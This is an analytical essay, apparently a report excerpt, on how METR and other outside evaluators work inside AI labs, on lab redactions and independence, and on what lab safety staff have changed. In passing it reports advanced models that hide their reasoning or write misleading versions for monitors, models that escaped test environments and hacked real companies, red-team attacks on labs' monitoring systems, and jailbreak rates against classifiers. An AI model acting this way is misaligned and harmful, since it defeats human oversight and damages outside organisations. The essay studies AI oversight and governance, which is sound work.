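METR says that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions during it. It offered silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Most careful writers would drop claims they couldn't defend. Avoiding comparisons matters more, because it most benefits labs that are doing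 worse than their rivals, and customers or legislators might want those comparisons most.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got closer to a lab's research in assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which labs meter the use of their models, and METR used most of them for data analysis.

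Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's time. That is decent for a single question, but a general inspection of a company with thousands of employees would cover only a small part of it in that time.

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, which neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic still shared extensive data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as describing "unprecedented access" that included training metrics, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for internal models.

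Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

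Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from one index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

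Access did add evidence about Anthropic's pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. METR also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place a model on the timeline even if the company never released it.

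Interviews with staff would have been a poor substitute for the data. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for a training run.

### What Anthropic removed

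Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and its redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. METR could say that it had seen intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks, but could not disclose their contents. The published benchmarks fit anything from a barely noticeable acceleration to nearly a tripling. Readers who accept "about twice as fast" as the best single figure are therefore relying partly on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. METR says they have to do this more than would be ideal.

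Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, also called the details commercially sensitive and admitted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The concern about accelerating other developers is reasonable, and many people in AI safety share it. But a company could use the same argument to remove evidence that made it look bad, and outsiders would have trouble telling which reason was the real one.

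METR had one useful protection, the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Without it, Anthropic's redactions could have made METR's conclusion look badly supported, and METR couldn't have explained why. A further protection would be to let a second evaluator, not chosen by Anthropic, read the same unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agreed. This would work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it would reveal no more to rival labs if the second evaluator kept the evidence confidential. Mowshowitz would rather have Congress subpoena the evidence, a stronger remedy first suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper.

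A lab can limit what an evaluator examines, as well as redact what it publishes. Anthropic and METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have shown something embarrassing, or it might just have been difficult to do. Readers know about it only because METR disclosed it.

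### The summer threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

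In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that they seemed to have crossed it.

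On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's view, by contrast, concerned models that existed in July. The announcement came five days after METR's review, but this doesn't show that METR caused it, since Anthropic had all of METR's evidence and more, and was preparing legal disclosures for investors. METR's access did let outsiders learn that the public and private versions of a safety report had differed in emphasis on an important number.

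### From visits to employee-like access

The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in October, so it is at best a partial test of that arrangement. The new terms look better in one respect, since Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its findings without a company veto. But Anthropic had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR published five days after the announcement. Publication rights seem to vary from project to project, so a group that is offered access should read the terms for each project.

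METR has also used shorter stays to attack the systems that labs use to monitor their own AI agents. An Anthropic staff member initiated one such exercise, in which a METR employee spent three weeks at the company. METR published an account of it in March 2026. The October exercise at OpenAI, with Redwood, covered the company's system as it existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A three-week visitor can find a weakness but usually has to rely on the lab's statement that it has been fixed. A team with continuing access could repeat the attack after the fix, which may be the best practical argument for embedding evaluators.

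Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised that embedded evaluators will verify whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. That is a much larger job than METR's eleven-week assessment. It would often require evaluators to see things that a company would prefer not to show them, and the cancelled check on computing power is a poor precedent for that.

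### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise as well as independence, and its criteria for independence cover equity, financial ties and operational ties. METR does fairly well on the financial criteria because it refuses money from the labs, but the embedded team relies on Anthropic's offices and equipment, which is an operational tie.

SE Gyges is not convinced that METR is independent of the labs, even financially, because they give it free tokens. Tokens are the main product labs sell, and Gyges thinks METR's supply may be worth millions of dollars. A group that has planned its research around free model use will find it expensive to fall out with the provider. Having several suppliers makes METR less dependent on any one of them, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have provided access and tokens.

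Gyges also examines where METR's donations come from. METR received $10 million from a Coefficient Giving-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. These links are weak evidence that anyone has influenced METR's findings. The concern about donors who own shares in a lab applies more strongly to Redwood and Resolution, which get large grants directly from Coefficient Giving.

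The point about staff numbers is harder to answer. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, and only some of them evaluate models. Gyges doubts that so few people could even keep a record of what Anthropic does, let alone check it. METR's recent fundraising should pay for more staff if it can find them.

METR disclosed that during the November assessment, one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This was sensible, but such conflicts will recur as long as labs want to hire the people who evaluate them. An accountant auditing a bank may also hope to work there, but an AI safety evaluator may have far fewer possible employers, and a lab can pay far more than a nonprofit.

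Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks. Gyges considers the comparison badly misleading because bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. For METR, losing access would be roughly like an auditor losing a client under the old rules in Gujarat, although no money changes hands.

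METR's behaviour is some evidence that it hasn't been thoroughly captured. It called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. In November METR complained publicly about redactions. A thoroughly captured evaluator would probably have made neither criticism. But outsiders can't count the criticisms METR considered and decided not to make, and its own account of the four-company exercise shows that there were some. Gyges is right that METR can't serve as a regulator, but that doesn't make its reports useless. Gyges's own case relies heavily on what METR has chosen to disclose about itself.

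### Auditors for everyone

Besides METR, Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Its largest arrangement is with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, compared with the $71 million in total commitments that METR raised over six months.

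Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture will therefore be Anthropic's evaluator, contractor and customer. It has plenty of other business and could survive losing this contract more easily than a small firm could, but the people running the evaluation unit might be more worried about losing it.

The rules below determined whether auditors in Gujarat were honest and whether their honesty had any effect. Anthropic's arrangements with METR and Accenture don't yet match the reformed audits on any of these rules, although METR's comes closest on payment.

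| Question | Gujarat after the reform | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Random assignment | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | A central fund | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Other technicians, for a sample of readings | Nobody, as far as is known | Not announced |
| Who can punish bad results? | The state regulator | Nobody through the arrangement itself | Nobody through the arrangement itself |

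More labs will soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The companies will also set up internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

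On that timetable, each company will have an auditor a month before anyone settles the minimum standards for what the company is meant to control. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as plants in Gujarat did under the rules that produced dishonest reports. The accord between six companies and a government was a good opportunity to set up a central fund, which Anthropic has said it would prefer to paying evaluators directly. The companies could still create one. If each paid in according to its size and a separate body assigned the auditors, no evaluator would depend on pleasing a particular lab.

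There may not be enough good auditors. If METR placed six people at each of the six companies, it would need 36 people, about its whole staff. The large consultancies can expand faster, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. More access would not fix a badly designed test, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

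The shortage gives independent groups with evaluation skills some bargaining power, at least for a while. A lab with a deadline may accept publication terms that it would have refused a year earlier. It may also decide that a firm with no history of criticizing labs is the easiest choice.

### What everyone else can use

Most independent safety groups aren't evaluators, and no lab has invited them to work on site. They can still do a lot with models that anyone can use. A researcher can pay for a public model by the token, give it thousands of test situations and publish the results without asking permission. This works for studying how a model behaves, such as whether it lies under pressure, but not for studying what happens inside it, because the lab keeps the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model does.

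Outside researchers with only public access also may not be able to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A five-person group that studies deception has no obvious way to qualify unless some of its work falls in one of those fields.

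Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, so outsiders can do almost everything with them that lab staff can do with a finished model. They can read a model's internal activity, retrain it, or plant a flaw to test whether a detection method finds it. The developer can't withdraw the model or object to the results. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the labs' unreleased models are further ahead.

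How much the delay matters depends on the question. A group can learn a great deal from an older model about why training sometimes produces models that cheat, because the training methods are similar. It can't rely on an older model to find out whether the newest one could evade its lab's monitoring, since the answer may have changed with the last release. Open weights also come without most of the training history, which limits their use for studying how bad behaviour develops during a large training run. A group can train its own small models to study this, but the results may not apply to large ones.

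The labs also release some of their own tools and documents. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* reports that in May Anthropic gave a new nonprofit Petri, a tool it uses to check its models for deception and other faults. Petri has one model put another through invented scenarios, and a third scores the transcripts. Outside groups can run the same kind of test as the lab and check whether they get the same result. They can also read the labs' risk reports for free. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the reports but found a lot of new information, some of it alarming, in the 186 pages Anthropic published in August.

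### The price of confidential access

A group that wants to see unreleased models or internal data has to show that it can protect them. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes one group's measures. METR's staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and its computers run only approved programs. Software monitors the logs for signs of a break-in. METR regularly consults outside security experts and tests its defences at least once a year. It has also obtained SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organization's security controls at one point in time.

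Attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models in 2026, and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A smaller group would be an easier target, and if it lost a lab's secrets, other small groups might find it harder to get access.

Confidentiality also hurts the research itself. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the people working on an evaluation see what the model writes. These rules are sensible, but they prevent other colleagues from spotting mistakes. In a group of five, one project with these restrictions could leave two people unable to share their work with the other three.

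Confidential access also restricts what researchers can say. METR tells its staff to base comments about labs only on public information and, outside official communications, to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to some capability. It also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they can access. A researcher who has seen evidence that a particular lab is far behind on safety may therefore have to keep quiet, while someone with no confidential information can guess as much on a podcast.

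A whole organization therefore doesn't need to take on these duties if only one of its projects requires them. It could send one or two people to work under an evaluator's security rules and keep everyone else on public and open-weight models, free to say what they like. The people it sent would have to be careful in conversations with their colleagues, possibly for years. The person who usually speaks for the organization in public would be a poor choice.

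## What safety staff inside labs have and have not changed

Safety researchers who work for a lab already have most of the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for. They can also find a problem while the lab still has time to fix it. Whether the lab fixes it seems to depend a lot on what it would have to give up. Safety staff have often changed how labs train and guard their models, especially when the new method also made a better product. Labs have delayed or restricted several releases for safety reasons, though it is often unclear how much their safety staff influenced those decisions. Staff have rarely changed a company's strategy when that would have meant losing an important customer or its lead over a rival.

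### Methods that reached products

The best-known success is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers worried about the long-term risks of AI, including Jan Leike, helped develop it at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. More generally, Goldman (2024) writes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people whose main worry was future systems.

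Labs had commercial reasons to adopt much of their safety staff's work. *OpenAI exodus*, a 2024 commentary, describes most of OpenAI's safety work outside its long-term team as human feedback and other efforts "with easy business cases". OpenAI would probably have adopted something like human feedback eventually anyway. The method may have done more harm than good by making chatbots good enough to start a race.

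A safeguard that costs the lab money is better evidence of influence. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma led research on classifiers, separate models that screen users' messages and the main model's replies. In the company's tests, classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but made the model about 24% more expensive to run. Anthropic still used such classifiers to block help with biological and similar weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

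None of these methods is sure to work on stronger models. Labs have long asked models to write out their reasoning so that monitors could catch dangerous plans. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, as saying researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Safety staff have clearly changed how labs build models, but it's much less certain that they have made the next generation controllable.

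### Releases that labs delayed or restricted

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of staff affecting a release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

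Even in this case, OpenAI had other reasons to move in the direction the researchers wanted. Customers don't want an agent that does things they never authorized, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The researchers' warning may have been decisive or only one reason among several, and outsiders can't tell which unless OpenAI releases its internal discussions.

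In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months. Outsiders can't tell whether safety staff had to fight for the restriction or executives wanted it from the beginning.

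Labs have also paused work before a model was ready for release. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from internal tests and hacked real companies, including Hugging Face, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. They also took steps to pause training, partly in response to a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees asked for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. But OpenAI started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The pause may have been long enough to repair a testing environment, but it hardly changed the direction of development.

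A written policy can help staff who want a delay, because they can point to a threshold the company has already accepted. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that its cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI's preparedness framework already set out how the company should respond to dangerous capabilities. Staff would have had more difficulty arguing for a delay if they had needed to invent the threshold that month, with a finished model waiting.

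The company can also rewrite the policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covers Anthropic's removal of a core safety commitment in early 2026. Staff who help write such a policy have influence for as long as executives keep it.

At least one safety executive may have lost her job for opposing a product. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after she had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. CNN (2026) reports that OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and that the company denied any connection with the issues she had raised. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true, and her colleagues would have had the same trouble. Some of them may have become more careful about objecting, whatever the true reason was.

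### When the change is expensive

*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* gives an unusually detailed account of an attempt to change a company's strategy. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 and told the story in Transformer, which covers AI policy. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, with no exception for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner sent Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and relatively junior staff did a first review. The senior staff never replied, and a few weeks later Google signed a deal that reportedly has fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

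Turner also had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wanted him to threaten to resign. Dean had already departed from Google's position by signing a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner infers that Dean never made the threat, reasoning that the contract would have contained at least some binding limits if he had. Turner more or less admits that this is a guess. Dean may have made the threat and Google may have refused to give in.

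Hassabis sees the company's conduct differently. After Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He had earlier told his biographer that he wanted a seat at the table to help decide safety issues when they came up. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but thinks it should have produced at least one concession. Staff who rely on a sympathetic executive also depend on that person keeping the job. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August to become chairman.

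Turner fairly asks when employees' influence would ever work if it could not produce a single binding provision in the Pentagon deal. But that deal was probably an unusually hard test. When Anthropic refused the same demand, the government labelled it a supply chain risk and damaged its business, so Google could see what might happen if it refused. Asking a lab to delay a model by three weeks is a much smaller request. Turner was also a research scientist without responsibility for military contracts, so the failure is weak evidence about how DeepMind treats its safety researchers' technical advice.

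Anthropic's refusal is evidence that a lab will sometimes accept a large loss. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that former OpenAI safety researchers founded the company after leaving over safety concerns, which may matter here. Their departure arguably changed the industry's strategy more than any memo they could have written at OpenAI. It also gave OpenAI its biggest competitor, which may have sped up the race.

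Staff who stay have more power when they act together, though they don't always use it as safety researchers would like. OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI is nothing without its people*. Altman was back within days, and three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) lost their seats. At least one signatory had second thoughts after learning more.

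The letter from 1,300 lab employees in July 2026 may have had some effect on strategy too. By 12 September both Altman and Dario Amodei were calling for AI development to slow down, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also publicly backed binding rules and voluntary steps to slow down. But the escapes had alarmed politicians as well as staff, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company also gives up very little by calling for everyone to slow down until it slows down itself.

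Laws are another test of whether a company will accept a burden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that the plan in 2022 had been to test for dangerous capabilities, get companies to commit to thresholds, and use the results as a template for legislation. When California's legislature considered such a bill, SB 1047, OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI might have had reasonable objections to that bill, but Kokotajlo thought its stated complaints were not made in good faith.

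### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had about 20 people. Ten months later its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

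According to Obsolete, Fortune later reported that Superalignment never got the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised. The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount, based on the 2023 total. If the company's computing power hypothetically tripled every year, that amount would be only about 2% of its total two years later. Still, OpenAI had publicly promised a specific share, and the team's leaders could not get the company to provide it.

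After the team ended, OpenAI responded by creating a safety and security committee to advise on critical decisions. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, acknowledged that some former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Some of the research therefore continued without the team that was meant to solve the problem by 2027.

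OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI had offered to support his independent work, and in his parting message to staff he called a job there an "incredibly high impact opportunity". But he also wrote that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much", even though he had helped write several versions of the company's publication policies. He believed that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, and said this wasn't controversial among OpenAI's leaders. If so, their agreement with him had not made the company ready.

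Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to a new team, Mission Alignment, whose job was to promote OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. In early 2026, about a year and a half after disbanding AGI Readiness, the company disbanded Mission Alignment too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

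In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced that he was leaving, and the company put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. This was the second such reorganization in under two years (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). According to WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote in a memo that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence". Glaese had been head of alignment and a vice president of research, so the merger did not put safety under someone from the product side.

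The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these risks. They disagree about whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team, which is partly a question of naming. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on self-improving AI.

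The team had already lost an earlier leader in 2024, when OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his senior safety role. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who found this particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only empowered person at OpenAI in a safety-focused role. A safety team that keeps changing leaders will struggle to gain influence, because each new leader has to earn executives' trust again.

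### Does spreading safety staff out weaken them?

OpenAI's reorganizations have mostly moved safety staff closer to the people who build its models, and there is a decent case for this. As The Next Web points out, a central team can end up collecting warnings while the engineers who could act on them work elsewhere. A separate team's reviews are also harder to fit in when a lab releases models often. A three-week review would take up a quarter of a twelve-week release cycle but three quarters of a four-week one, and managers on the shorter cycle would be tempted to go ahead without it.

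A safety researcher in a product team usually has a manager who wants to ship the product. Dividing risks by subject can also hide dangers that come from combinations of abilities. For example, a model might be fairly good at both hacking and working unsupervised. The person responsible for each area might pass it, even though the two abilities together are dangerous. Twenty people on one team can also threaten to resign together far more easily than twenty people spread across ten teams.

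In 2026, OpenAI still had a dedicated Preparedness team when its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. After the July changes, the company slowed one model in August and held back another in September. On those facts alone, the new arrangement looks better. But the evidence is inconclusive, because politicians and journalists were by then watching OpenAI closely, and it would probably have become more cautious under any arrangement. The company has not said who made the August decision.

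In August, The Next Web proposed a good test: whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. The result is ambiguous, because OpenAI announced in September that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, but only after The Wall Street Journal had reported the delay.

Spreading safety researchers across a lab's teams probably helps them get a method adopted, because they need engineers' cooperation. But it probably makes it harder to refuse a release, which takes authority and a view of all the risks. A lab could place most of its safety researchers in other teams and keep a small central group with the power to stop a launch. The new structure OpenAI describes, with Jain at the top, is fairly close to this. Its value depends largely on whether Jain can stop a release that executives want.

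### What people said when they left

Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. He warned that the world was "in peril" and that the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). His research had reached a product, so the warning is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a researcher nobody listened to. But he described pressure rather than a particular decision that went wrong, so his claim is almost impossible to check.

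Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention, but it is weaker evidence about safety teams. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". This could explain why a lab full of worried people might still not slow down, since each of them can believe a pause would only help someone worse.

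Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes him more believable, though it proves only that he was sincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed, so two well-informed people with similar views of the danger drew opposite conclusions about whether to leave.

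David Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. He resigned in October after three and a half years and 12 of those reports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports on his essay in The Atlantic, which argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

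Readers can check Robinson's argument without trusting him, by looking at whether OpenAI's failures have been getting bigger. The attack on Hugging Face suggests they have. A defender of OpenAI could argue that small failures teach a company how to prevent large ones, but this holds only while the failures are small enough to recover from, which Robinson doubts. His career also shows how someone can have an important safety job without much power over the outcome, because a launch report mostly describes a model that the company already intends to release.

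OpenAI's critics think it fits badly with many safety researchers, and according to The Decoder, Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety. The departures continued in 2026. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and of Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams.

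### The doubts of people who stayed

In November 2026 Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the labs to stop training new models. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but it isn't a survey, so their views could be those of most safety staff or of a worried minority. Worried people also have more reason to call a reporter.

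OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". If these accounts are accurate, staff concerns have had some effect on both companies. The sources feared that executives would choose profits when the decision became expensive enough.

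Some insiders want labs to keep future frontier models for internal use. This might protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It could also reduce safety staff's influence. Staff can delay a launch because it has a date, a report and customers waiting for it. A model that never launches may spread through a company's own work without a comparable point when someone has to approve it.

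### Why the public record misleads

Safety staff look less influential than they are because their successes are mostly confidential, while departures are public. A researcher who persuades a lab to fix a dangerous flaw before release usually can't tell anyone, and may not want to embarrass the colleagues who missed it. A researcher who fails can resign and publish an essay about it. Companies, however, choose which successes to announce, and prefer the ones that make them look responsible.

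These biases don't cancel out in any predictable way. Take two imaginary labs whose safety staff each raise 100 objections in a year.

| | Lab that listens | Lab that mostly doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Objections accepted | 60 | 10 |
| Accepted objections the company announces | 2 | 2 |
| Rejected objections that lead to a public resignation | 3 | 3 |

Newspaper readers would see two successes and three resignations at each lab, so they could not tell which lab listened to its staff six times as often as the other.

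Confidentiality agreements distort the record further. In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that such agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports. OpenAI had also required departing staff to promise never to criticize it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*. The practice became public because of him. Few people could afford to do the same, so the public testimony leaves out an unknown number of people who signed to keep their shares.

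People who speak up have their own reasons to slant their accounts. Those who gave up a large salary want to believe the sacrifice was necessary, while staff who remain want to believe their work matters and may own shares that will lose value if customers think otherwise. Even people who leave on principle may keep quiet to avoid scaring other careful people away from the lab. Obsolete suspects that this concern influenced Brundage, who used part of his farewell to urge colleagues to speak their minds.

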